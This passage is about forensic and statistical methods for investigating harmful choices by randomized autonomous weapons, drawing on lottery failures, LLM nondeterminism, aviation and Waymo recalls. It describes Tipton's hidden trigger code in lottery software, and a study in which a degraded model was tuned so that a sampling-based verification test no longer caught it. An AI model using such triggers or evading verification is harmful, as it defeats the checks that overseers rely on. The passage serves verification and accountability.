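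Men born late in the year were more likely to be placed early in the draft order. Starr (1997), in *Nonrandom Risk*, splits both the year and the draft order in half. Of the 183 dates in the second half of the year, 109 landed in the half of the order to be called first, compared with 74 of the 183 in the first half of the year. A fair drawing would put about 91.5 from each group there. The chi-square value is 13.4, which a fair drawing would exceed less than once in 2,000 times. Officials redesigned the procedure for the next year's lottery, and the same test gave 0.46, an ordinary value for a fair drawing.

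Officials had made a similar mistake in 1940. They poured numbered capsules into a bowl about a hundred at a time and stirred them with a paddle that witnesses thought was too small to reach the deeper ones. None of the numbers between 300 and 600 came up in the first 2,400 draws. The odds against that in a fair draw were more than 10⁴¹ to one.

Nobody could replay either drawing, so critics had only the results and a description of the procedure. They needed both, because anyone who tries enough ways of grouping the dates will eventually find a lopsided one by luck. About one in twenty will cross the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap between early and late months is convincing because one would expect it from the way officials loaded the box.

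The second case involved a coding error in the US diversity visa lottery, which gives people from countries with little recent immigration to the United States a chance to apply for permanent residence. For the 2012 lottery, a new State Department program was supposed to select winners from a shuffled list of entries, but it selected them from the original order. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *Smirnov v. Clinton*, about 98% of the roughly 100,000 winners had applied in the first two days of a thirty-day period. The court put the number of entries at more than 19 million, while the D.C. Circuit (2012) gave almost 15 million petitions, but the bias was far too large to be chance on either figure. The department learned of the problem from public comments, after 22,316 people had already seen that they had won. It voided the results and held a new drawing.

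The program had passed its tests. *Review of the FY 2012 Diversity Visa Program Selection Process* (Geisel, 2011) found that the testers had checked only whether each region had the right limit and whether the total number of winners was correct, and both can be right even when the order is not random. The office had also dropped a commercial program that had worked for years and left its own independent verification team out of the project. Running the new program twice with different seeds would probably have caught the error, because the winners would have been the same both times.

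The third lottery failed because an insider, Eddie Tipton, rigged it. He was the security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association and wrote software for the machines that drew numbers for several state lotteries. In 2015 a jury convicted him over a $16.5 million Hot Lotto jackpot in Iowa from December 2010. An appeal later overturned that verdict because prosecutors had run out of time to bring some of the charges, but by then he had a plea deal. At the trial, prosecutors theorized that he had installed a program that deleted itself after rigging the drawing. They later learned that this may have been wrong, according to the Daily Herald's *Court says Iowa lottery rigging investigation took too long* (2017).

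Investigators found the code that explained the fraud on another lottery's machines. Fox News' *Lottery insider's brother arrested in $16.5M jackpot rigging scandal* reports that the other computers Tipton worked on had been erased or destroyed, but Wisconsin still had the machines from its Megabucks game. The code was in a file that differed from the one the association had submitted for outside verification, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2016). The file behaved normally unless three conditions held: the date was the 147th, 327th or 363rd day of the year, the day was a Wednesday or Saturday, and the time was after 8 p.m. When all three held, it built its seeds from known facts, such as the machine's name and the game's range of numbers, so someone who knew the method could work out the winning numbers in advance.

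A consultant, Herb Delahanty, identified four drawings between December 2007 and December 2010 that met the conditions. When he recreated those conditions on the original machines, they produced exactly the winning numbers. This match was evidence of fraud, because a machine with properly random seeds would have given different numbers each time. A chi-square test would almost certainly have missed the fraud, because the four drawings were among more than 300 over those three years and a result like 7-10-35-38-45-49 looks like any other.

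An accomplice told investigators that Tipton said the altered file had the same size and checksum as the legitimate one. A checksum is a simpler fingerprint than a cryptographic hash and easier to forge, so a matching checksum is weaker evidence that a weapon's software is unaltered. Repeated runs would have exposed the altered file only if the machine's clock was set to one of the trigger dates, so investigators should replay a weapon's decision at its recorded date and time.

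### Randomness that nobody approved

Many AI models can give different answers to the same input even when their operators have turned off all deliberate randomness. The company Thinking Machines Lab asked a large language model the same question 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick its top-ranked next word, and got 80 different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes this result and explains its cause.

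Part of the cause is rounding. A calculator that keeps only three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes the same effect in graphics chips, which keep more digits but split long sums into parts and add them in parallel.

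*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) recounts Thinking Machines' conclusion that the order of addition changes between runs mainly because the batch size changes. A batch is the group of requests that a server processes together, and a busy server makes bigger ones. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this variation between runs, because the seed controls only the deliberate random choices, a distinction that *The Token Not Taken* (2026) makes.

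These studies are about language models, and a drone's selector might be a few lines of ordinary code. But the selector may depend on an AI model to classify the situation. Suppose a server at headquarters estimates the probability that an alarm is part of a large raid, and at 0.5 or above it switches to a distribution in which the drone always guards the river. The estimate is 0.4999 when three drones query the server at once and 0.5001 when five do. The random number is 0.93 both times, but the drone goes to the road in the first case and to the river in the second. Two soldiers could then die because three drones were querying the server instead of five.

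A choice that depended on how busy the server was would be a design defect rather than an unlucky draw, because nobody approved a distribution that varies with server load. The defect is a coding error if the specification required repeatable decisions, and a specification flaw if it didn't mention the matter. An investigator who replays the decision on an idle laboratory machine may never see it.

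Engineers can remove much of this variation. Thinking Machines wrote code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which slowed the main calculations by about 20%. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), the method works only within one type of chip. In tests described in that paper, the same model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% depending on the type and number of chips and the batch size. Investigators should therefore replay a decision on the same hardware and, if they can, with the same batch. If the weapon used an AI model run by someone else, they also need that model's recorded responses, because the weapon's seed doesn't determine them. *SenWorld* (2026) makes this point about a simulation whose characters rely on an outside language model.

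When investigators cannot replay a decision exactly, they can check how close it was. Karvonen and colleagues compare a model's output with that of a trusted copy using the same seed. The model gives each option a score, adds a random amount set by the seed, and picks the option with the highest total. If the trusted copy picks a different option, the researchers measure how far the recorded choice's total falls below the highest total in the copy. Rounding could explain a small gap, but a large one suggests that something else went wrong. In their tests, more than 98% of tokens (words or pieces of words) matched exactly.

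However, their method needed 100 to 500 tokens to detect a wrong seed reliably, and often 1,000 to 5,000 to detect subtler faults. A language model can produce that many in a few answers, but the drone makes only one choice per alarm. For the truck, the comparison could usefully show whether the fatal choice was a near-tie, but it probably couldn't show that the selector was working correctly.

Without the seed, investigators have to rely on how often each option comes up. Karvonen and colleagues estimate that this kind of test needs five to ten times as many samples as a seed-based one to detect some faults. It is also easier to fool. When they adjusted a degraded model so that its average score on the test matched the proper model's, the test did little better than guessing, while the seed-based method still worked. Accidental faults can also last for some time. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic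 disclosed a bug that had gone undetected for weeks. It had prevented the company's models from picking their most likely next words, which sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

### When the weapon has destroyed its own records

An interceptor's memory is destroyed when it explodes. Investigators may still have the data it transmitted before it fired, the logs of the base's server, and radar tracks showing which way it flew. They also have the other drones of the same version, which can be as useful as Wisconsin's surviving lottery machines were. Examining a surviving drone can reveal a coding error that all of them share, but not a failed chip in the drone that exploded or the number that drone drew.

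In some cases investigators could work out the seed. Suppose the software takes its seed from the clock at start-up, in milliseconds, and investigators know the start-up time to within a ten-second window. That leaves 10,000 possible seeds. About 1,000 of them will give "road" for the fatal alarm, so a match on that choice alone proves nothing. But suppose the server also logged the drone's previous 40 choices since start-up, four of them for the road. The chance that any given wrong seed reproduces all 40 is 0.9³⁶ × 0.1⁴, or about two in a million. If one of the 10,000 seeds fits, it is almost certainly the right one, and investigators can use it to work out what the drone should have chosen for the fatal alarm.

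If investigators can calculate the seed this way, an enemy with a captured drone and a good view of the base could do the same and predict the next choice. The weapon then has a design defect, even if the fatal draw was genuine.

If investigators have neither the seed nor the number, they can establish only that the road was a permitted choice and that surviving drones choose it about as often as they should. This evidence is consistent with either an unlucky draw or a failed chip in the destroyed drone.

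### What the drone should have recorded

American test guidance covers part of this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends "cognitive instrumentation", meaning tools inside the system that capture data during testing and operation. The data may include sensor readings, the system's internal picture of its surroundings and its "decision-making pathways", and are meant to let testers tell coding errors from poor algorithms, insufficient training data and faulty hardware. The guidebook also recommends logging for fault diagnosis after a mission and documenting the steps needed to reproduce any failure that testers find.

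This advice isn't binding, and its list of data doesn't name the seed or the random number. The phrase "decision-making pathways" could cover them, but a contractor could reasonably decide that it doesn't and deliver a weapon whose choices nobody can replay.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives more specific recommendations, though for software agents that browse the web or make purchases rather than for weapons. It recommends that incident reports include the exact version of the model and system, along with settings such as the random seed where these aren't sensitive. It also recommends that developers keep complete activity logs and a record of changes between versions, and that for serious incidents they give investigators access to the same version in the same runtime environment. A weapon's seed is sensitive because an enemy who obtained it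 might predict later choices. Using a fresh seed for every alarm would reduce that risk.

*Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026) counts a decision as reconstructable only if an independent engineer can find the action taken, the alternatives, and the reason for preferring that action in the robot's log. For a random choice, the reason is the random number together with the distribution in use at the time. The paper also scores a log by the share of time it covers, which is less helpful here because a log missing six seconds from a minute would score 90%, even if the drone made its choice in those six seconds.

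For the burnt truck, an adequate record would include the hash of the software, the inputs and how the drone classified them, the probability distribution in use, the seed and the draw's position in the sequence (or the random number itself), the selected action and the time. If a shared server made the choice, the record should also include the batch. The drone should send all this to the base before it acts, because it may not return.

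Sending the record early also protects against forgery. About one seed in ten gives "road", so someone who wanted the inquiry to blame an unlucky draw could find a suitable seed afterwards in seconds, and every replay with that seed would give "road" too. Investigators can rule this out only if they can show that the seed was recorded before the drone took off, in a form nobody could change unnoticed.

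## What one harmful event, or several, says about a defect

If the drone that fired over the burnt truck left no record of its random number, investigators can still ask how often drones of its type cause such harm. Even a single death is some evidence about whether the type has a defect. The strength of that evidence depends on how many sorties ended harmlessly and how likely a defect seemed beforehand.

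### From one harm to a probability

A working selector would put the drone above an allied truck at about one alarm in 500. A selector jammed on "road" would do so at about one alarm in 50, because that is how often a truck is on that stretch. The deaths are therefore ten times more probable if the selector has jammed. Ten is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. A jam isn't necessarily ten times more probable than a fair draw, because jams may be very rare.

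Another invented weapon, a patrol drone, illustrates how the ratio combines with that rarity. Its approved risk is one harm in 10,000 sorties. Engineers think a certain design defect would raise the risk to one in 200, and they estimate from experience with similar software that this type of drone has a 2% chance of having the defect. Drones of this type kill one bystander in their first 100 sorties.

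Of 10,000 weapon types like this one, about 200 would have the defect and 9,800 would not. If each type is flown 100 times and the risk per sortie is *p*, the probability of exactly one harm is 100 × *p* × (1 − *p*)⁹⁹, since the harm can occur on any of the 100 sorties and the other 99 must be harmless. That comes to 30.4% for a defective type and 0.99% for a sound one, so about 61 defective types and 97 sound types would have exactly one harm on their record. Of these 158 types, 39% are defective.

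Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the imaginary weapons. Write P(defect | evidence) for the probability of a defect given the evidence. The probability that the weapon has a defect and the evidence also occurs can be written in two ways:

P(defect) × P(evidence | defect) = P(evidence) × P(defect | evidence)

The same equation holds with "sound" in place of "defect". Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(evidence) and leaves the rule in its odds form:

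P(defect | evidence) / P(sound | evidence) = [P(defect) / P(sound)] × [P(evidence | defect) / P(evidence | sound)]

The odds of a defect after the evidence are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The odds before were 2 to 98, or about 0.0204. The harm is fifty times as probable with the defect, but each of the 99 harmless sorties is slightly less probable with it, so the likelihood ratio is 50 × (0.995/0.9999)⁹⁹, or about 31. Multiplying gives odds of about 0.63 to 1, which is again a 39% chance of a defect.

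| Record | Likelihood ratio | Chance of the defect |
|---|---|---|
| No harm in 100 sorties | 0.61 | 1.2% |
| One harm in 100 | 31 | 39% |
| Two harms in 100 | about 1,500 | 97% |
| One harm in 800 | about 1 | 2% |
| One harm in 20,000 | about 10⁻⁴¹ | practically zero |

One harm in about 800 sorties leaves the odds of a defect unchanged. In 20,000 sorties, a sound weapon type would cause two harms on average and a defective one about 100, so a single harm is close to what the approved risk predicts and almost rules out this defect. Investigators should not take the likelihood ratio of 10⁻⁴¹ literally, though, because it is far more likely that someone left incidents out of the log or misjudged what the defect would do.

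The jump from 39% to 97% holds only if the two harms were independent. If two drones fired at the same raid above the same convoy, the second death adds much less evidence of a defect.

The 2% starting figure is a guess, and the result depends on it. With a starting figure of 0.2%, one harm in 100 sorties gives about a 6% chance of a defect, and with 10% it gives 77%. An inquiry can publish the likelihood ratio so that readers can apply it to their own starting figure. The harm rate of one in 200 for a defective design is also a guess, but it leaves less room for manipulation, because for one harm in 100 sorties no assumed rate gives a ratio above about 37.

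A commander deciding whether to fly tomorrow can use the 39% to estimate the risk on the next sortie. If there is a 39% chance that the risk is one in 200 and a 61% chance that it is one in 10,000, the overall risk is about one in 500, or twenty times the risk officials approved.

### A defect that appears only at night

The calculation for 20,000 sorties rules out a defect that raises the risk on every sortie. Now suppose that only 100 of those sorties were at night, that the one harm happened at night, and that the suspected defect affects only night flights, perhaps because of a fault in how the drone reads its infrared camera. The outcomes of the 19,900 day sorties are equally probable with or without such a defect, so they cancel out of the likelihood ratio. One harm in the remaining 100 sorties gives a ratio of 31. If the chance of a night defect was initially 2%, it is now 39%.

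The night defect would raise the fleet's average rate of harm from one in 10,000 sorties to about one in 8,000. Over 20,000 sorties, investigators would expect about 2.5 harms instead of two, a difference too small to detect from a handful of deaths.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a partial remedy for this problem. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes how the agency calculates both a "fleet risk", the number of fatal accidents or deaths it expects over a period, and an "individual risk", the rate of fatal injuries per flight-hour. The individual risk can reveal an unacceptable danger to people on certain aircraft even when the fleet risk looks acceptable because few aircraft are exposed.

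Splitting the record by setting can mislead investigators, because those who notice that the harm happened at night could equally have noticed that it happened in rain, near the coast or under a new crew. If they began with a 2% chance of some defect and ten equally plausible settings for it, the chance of a night defect was initially 0.2%, and one harm in 100 night sorties raises it only to about 6%. It helps if the engineers list the suspect settings before anyone looks at the conditions in which the harm happened.

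### Counting the chances for a rare error

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened, and it is often unclear what to count. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, faced this difficulty when it reviewed the use of Patriot air-defence missiles in the 2003 Iraq campaign. Patriot has human crews and doesn't choose at random. Its batteries fired on coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three aircrew.

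The Defense Science Board (2005) counted 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot fire units. It concluded that the units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very improbable error could end in fratricide. If every unit had tracked every flight once, there would have been about 2.5 million observations. The real figure is uncertain because no unit covered the whole country and some aircraft would have passed the same unit repeatedly.

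Two incidents amount to about one in 20,000 flights but only about one in 1.2 million observations. The right figure depends on the cause. Investigators should count observations if the radar has a separate chance of misreading an aircraft each time a battery tracks it. They should count flights if an aircraft's identification transponder is broken, because it will then fail to answer every battery it passes. Either way, they have to compare the result with an approved risk expressed in the same unit. Otherwise, a manufacturer could make a bad record look sixty times better by dividing by observations when officials had approved a risk per flight.

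The Board also compared the 41,000 flights with the nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If the batteries had mistaken just one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile, they would have raised 41 false alarms alongside nine real ones. A crew that trusted an alarm because the system was "99.9% accurate" would usually have been wrong.

An occasional error is unsurprising when exposure is high, but that doesn't make it acceptable. The Board still called for repairs to the identification system, which had already performed badly in exercises, and criticized Patriot's largely automatic design. It also found that there was often too little data to tell exactly what had failed.

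### One in 342 million

A patrol drone with no defect has only about a 1% chance of causing any harm in 100 sorties. In the example, a drone that had caused such a harm had a 39% chance of being defective. Concluding that the chance is 99% would be the prosecutor's fallacy, which mistakes the probability of the evidence if a suspect is innocent for the probability that the suspect is innocent given the evidence.

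The name comes from criminal trials. The case of Lucia de Berk, a Dutch children's nurse, shows how much damage such numbers can do. A court convicted her in 2003 of four murders and three attempted murders, and an appeal court raised this to seven murders and three attempts in 2004, according to *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence* (2022). Much of the suspicion came from a calculation by Elffers, a law psychologist, that an innocent nurse would have had a 1 in 342 million chance of being on duty for so many deaths and resuscitations.

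A court has to weigh one unlikely explanation against another, because murderers are also extremely rare among nurses. So 1 in 342 million is not the chance that she was innocent. The figure was also wrong. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, recalculated it from the data Elffers had used, which covered three hospital wards. De Berk had worked 201 of the 1,734 shifts, and 14 of the 27 incidents had happened during hers.

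| Method | Chance of at least 14 incidents for an innocent nurse |
|---|---|
| Calculate each ward separately and multiply (Elffers) | 1 in 342 million |
| Combine the wards | 1 in 3.8 million |
| Combine the wards and let nurses differ | 1 in 49 |

Elffers was wrong to multiply the probabilities from different wards, because doing so penalizes a nurse for working in several places. If a nurse had an ordinary record on each of twenty wards, with a one in two chance of doing worse on each, multiplying those chances would make her record look like a one-in-a-million event.

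The last line of the table comes from dropping the assumption that every nurse faces the same risk on every shift. Some nurses work more nights or weekends, and some are quicker to call a doctor, which is how an event gets onto the list. Gill and colleagues gave each nurse a personal rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with the observed average. At the average rate, a nurse working 201 shifts would see 3.13 incidents. When rates vary in this way, the chance of at least 14 is (3.13/4.13)¹⁴, or about 1 in 49. The exponential distribution assumes large differences between nurses, but nobody had measured how much they really differ. So 1 in 49 isn't a reliable estimate either, but it shows how heavily the original figure depended on the assumption that all nurses face the same risk.

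Getting from the corrected figure of one in 49 to the odds of guilt still requires Bayes' rule. If, purely for illustration, one nurse in 100,000 is a serial killer and a killer would certainly have this many incidents, the odds are still about 2,000 to 1 in favor of innocence.

The people who collected the data also, in effect, selected it to fit the suspect. Gill and colleagues report that investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts and relied on the memories of witnesses who knew whom they were looking for. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) reports that several medical experts classified incidents as suspicious explicitly because she had been present. On one ward, all eight recorded incidents fell within her 142 shifts and none in the other 887. If incidents fall on shifts at random, the chance of that is about 1 in 9 million. If people had forgotten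 just eight incidents in those 887 shifts, the chance would be 1 in 1,889.

De Berk was acquitted at a retrial in 2010. The decisive step was discrediting the toxicological evidence for one death, because the rest of the case depended on that death.

Investigators of a weapon can just as easily select their data after the fact. If 100 sound patrol drones each fly 100 sorties, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will cause harm, and that drone will have a record of one harm in 100 sorties. To test for a design defect, which every drone shares, investigators have to count all 10,000 sorties. They can use the single drone's record to test for a failed part, but they must then start from the chance that one particular drone has such a fault.

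After a death, officers may also go through old logs and relabel ordinary turns as early signs of the defect. Investigators can guard against this by writing down what counts as an incident before searching the logs, and by giving them to reviewers who don't know which software version each drone was running.

### What harmless tests can show

Testers want to rule out a defect before anyone dies. If the risk per trial is *p*, the chance of completing *n* trials without harm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in 10,000, that chance falls to 5% at about 30,000 trials, so testers need about that many harmless trials to show, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in 10,000. At ten flights a day, that would take more than eight years. If one harm occurs, they need about 47,000 trials in total.

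As a rule of thumb, *n* harmless trials put the risk per trial below about 3/*n*. A thousand harmless flights therefore show only that the risk per flight is below about one in 330, a limit thirty times the approved figure.

The test also often rejects acceptable weapons. A drone that exactly meets the approved risk has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without causing harm. To have an even chance of passing, its true risk would have to be about one in 43,000.

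A serious defect is much easier to test for. About 600 harmless trials can rule out a risk of one in 200 at the same confidence. A short test program can therefore catch the patrol drone's suspected defect, but it can't confirm that the drone's risk is as low as the approved level. This difference matters when lawyers later ask what the testers should have found.

All these numbers hold only if the trials resemble real use. Thirty thousand daytime flights would not reveal a fault that appears only at night. Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, but it cannot test how a drone responds to a night convoy if nobody thought to include one.

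### Watching a fleet as it flies

Once the weapon is in service, commanders will want to check the figures after every incident. Ordinary significance tests don't allow for repeated checks. With many common tests, five equally spaced checks at a 5% threshold carry about a 14% chance of a false alarm. While working on military problems during the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald developed a sequential test that permits a check after every trial.

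For the patrol drone, the people monitoring the fleet would keep a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1. Every harmless sortie multiplies it by about 0.995, and every harm multiplies it by 50. They ground the fleet if the ratio reaches 100. If the weapon is sound, the ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however often they check it. One harm isn't enough to ground the fleet, but two are if both occur within about the first 655 sorties. If the ratio falls to 1/100, which takes about 940 harmless sorties, they can stop worrying about this particular defect.

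In practice they shouldn't stop, because a software update could introduce the defect later. But if they just keep multiplying, a long harmless record will delay its detection. After 5,000 harmless sorties the ratio is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, and a newly defective fleet would have to cause at least eight harms before the alarm went off.

One solution is to restart the count at every update. Another is to keep the ratio from falling below 1, a method called a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Any two harms within about 655 sorties of each other then trigger the alarm. A defective fleet would trigger it after about 400 sorties on average, and a sound fleet roughly once every 170,000 sorties.

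Either way, two people may die before the alarm sounds. The monitors could get an earlier warning by counting something more frequent than deaths, such as interceptions with a vehicle close by. They would first have to establish how often a weapon without a defect produces such near misses.

### The estimate after the first 737 MAX crash

Regulators of civilian machines have had to act on counts like these. Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed in October 2018 after a faulty sensor caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the plane's nose down. The FAA soon sent airlines an emergency directive reminding pilots how to respond. In December it estimated how many more crashes to expect, and although the estimate was alarming, it let the 737 MAX keep flying.

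The FAA's method multiplies the number of times a fault will probably occur by the chance that each occurrence leads to disaster and by the severity of the result. For the 737 MAX, the agency assumed that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* recounts that the agency estimated more than 15 fatal crashes, killing more than 2,900 people, over about 30 years in a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed MCAS.

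The FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, which it expected by July 2019. In February a senior FAA official described the Lion Air crash to members of Congress as a "one-off". Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following month, killing everyone on board.

The second crash was strong evidence that the estimate had been too low. Fifteen crashes spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft and 30 years is one crash per 9,600 aircraft-years. The two crashes were less than five months apart, and fewer than 400 MAXs flew in that time, for a total of under 170 aircraft-years. The chance of another crash in that time was therefore below 2% based on the FAA's figures, or a little higher if the future fleet would average fewer than 4,800 aircraft.

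The assumption about pilots seems the most likely to be wrong. Because the method multiplies its terms, a failure rate of one pilot in ten would have raised the estimate from 15 crashes to 150. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". The committee found that Boeing had not given this result to the FAA.

But even the low estimate was one fatal crash every two years, and the FAA did not ground the fleet in response. The method sets no threshold for grounding, and only the FAA's administrator can order a grounding. The House committee could not establish which senior officials had seen the estimate. The National Academies later criticized the agency for not fully accounting for uncertainty in such figures, and government auditors recommended that it document how it decides whether to ground a fleet. The FAA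 accepted the auditors' recommendation, according to HSToday.

### How many broken wheels make a defect

In the 1970s, an American court had to decide how many failures are enough to prove a defect. General Motors had fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of wheel that sometimes broke. The government ordered General Motors to warn owners of a defect, but the company refused, blaming owners who had overloaded their trucks.

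In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, including foreseeable misuse. The number only has to be more than trivial. The court's listed factors included the part's failure rate, the failure rates of comparable parts and the part's importance to safety. The government had sworn statements from 160 owners describing 436 wheel failures, and its statistician projected that it could have documented 1,503. The court called the larger figure clearly significant, although it was less than 0.2% of the 810,000 wheels.

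The government doesn't have to show why a part failed if the part was meant to last as long as the vehicle. The manufacturer can defend itself by proving that owners abused the part in ways nobody could have foreseen. The court let General Motors try to prove this because some of the government's own witnesses had badly overloaded their trucks. The court also accepted that a part might be defective in only one kind of use. Its example was a component that fails in police cars but not in family cars, which is similar to the drone that is dangerous only at night.

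This law covers motor vehicles, and its test would be awkward to apply to a randomized weapon, because even a sound patrol drone is expected to cause one harm in 10,000 sorties, whereas a sound wheel shouldn't break at all. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), a later case about cars whose wheels allegedly locked during braking, the D.C. Circuit called broken wheels "eloquent manifestations of a defect" but treated circumstantial evidence of poor performance differently. The burnt truck is circumstantial evidence in this sense. Investigators would have to show that such deaths were more frequent than officials had approved, and a handful of cases might not be enough.

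### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless Waymo taxi drove around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October based on this one incident, which it had found in a media report. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites this mileage as a reason to think that similar incidents had probably happened before.

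That was a reasonable ground for looking further, but most of those miles turned out to have been driven without the fault Waymo found. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the behavior appeared only with a software release that most of the fleet received in mid-September. The cars had long had a feature meant to keep them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior, and some cars then classified themselves as blocking the school bus and drove on. Dividing the incidents by 100 million miles would have obscured this new design defect by including years of driving with older software.

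Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analyzing an increase in how often its cars passed stopped school buses. No car had hit anyone, so the company had early warning from frequent, harmless events. It installed a fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault.

The incidents continued, and by 20 November the school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded 19, an average of 1.5 a week, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district told NHTSA five had occurred in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. At the earlier rate, four or five would be expected in three weeks, so there was no sign of improvement.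 But Waymo was still installing the fix for much of that time, and five incidents are too few to measure a change.

At least one later incident had a different immediate cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote employee a query about whether the bus's signals were on. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A count of Waymo's school bus incidents therefore combines the effects of a coding or specification problem with those of human error, and fixing the coding or specification problem completely would still leave some incidents.

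In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had been adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). These later incidents show that cars with the fix could still pass stopped buses, but the fix may still have made such incidents less frequent. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while almost a year had passed since the fix. If, for example, there were 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 25 in the next fifty, most would have happened after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than three quarters.

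Waymo's safety chief said its cars are safer than human drivers around school buses (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). The company also says it has had no citations since March 2026. In late November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles over two other faults, involving closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

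Outsiders can't check whether the school-bus fix reduced the rate of incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential. Outsiders would also need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met before and after the fix.

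## Malfunctions that look like chance

Counting incidents will rarely reveal a fault that appears only occasionally. Suppose a loose connection makes the drone's selector return "road" at one alarm in 200, whatever random number it has drawn. The share of trips to the road would then rise from 10% to 10.45%. Investigators would need about 35,000 recorded choices for an 80% chance of noticing the increase, and a base with two alarms a week would take more than 300 years to collect them.

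Investigators can do better by looking at when the odd choices happened. Most intermittent faults depend on at least one of the temperature, the hours since start-up and the drone's serial number, none of which affects a fair draw. The evidence about these faults comes from crewed weapons, airliners and data centers, none of which used random draws.

### Why a fault comes and goes

A cracked solder joint can open when cold or vibration flexes the circuit board, then close again a second later. The crack or a burn may be visible under a microscope or X-ray, and the log may show signals dropping out whenever the engine ran hard. Engineers can trigger the fault by shaking, heating and cooling the unit while it runs. They should do some of this testing before opening the case, because pushing a loose board back into its socket can fix the fault.

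Radiation can change what a memory chip stores, usually without leaving a mark. Cosmic rays hitting the atmosphere produce fast particles, and one of these can flip a bit from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. Suppose the drone draws a number from 0 to 999 and flies to the river if it is below 900, which in binary is 1110000100. If a particle flips the first digit, the limit becomes 388, and the drone will choose the road 61% of the time until someone restarts it. A teardown will find nothing wrong with the chip. Memory with error correction would have caught the flip and could have logged it. Without such a log, the best test is to replay the decision on a second machine. If the drone drew 512 and flew to the road, the second machine, given the same number, will choose the river. Engineers can also fire particles at an identical chip to learn how often its bits flip, but that can't show that one flipped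 on the night.

Timing conflicts, which programmers call race conditions, occur when two parts of a program use the same data and the result depends on which reaches it first. The drone's software might be replacing one list of probabilities with another just as the selector reads them, so the selector gets half of each. The main trace is a pair of log entries a few milliseconds apart. An ordinary replay may not reproduce the error because it feeds in events in a tidy order, and extra logging can change the timing enough to hide it.

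A conflict of this kind silenced the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room before the North American blackout of August 2003. General Electric, which made the software, told the news site SecurityFocus that the program had run for more than three million hours without the error appearing. Engineers took about eight weeks to find it through stress testing, in which they fed alarms into the program while deliberately slowing parts of it down.

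### Processors that get sums wrong

Some processors get particular calculations wrong without giving an error message, a fault engineers call silent data corruption. *Cores that don't count* (2021) reports that Google engineers found a few such cores in every several thousand machines. One core made a mistake when encrypting data and exactly reversed it when decrypting, so it could read data it had encrypted, but other machines got gibberish.

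Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. Software that relied on such calculations to work out file sizes treated some files as empty and lost them. In the largest count, a 2023 study, Alibaba researchers examined more than a million processors and found that 3.61 in every 10,000 were faulty. Some went wrong only when hot. Graphics chips have the problem too. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model on about 16,000 of them, it attributed six interruptions in 54 days to silent data corruption.

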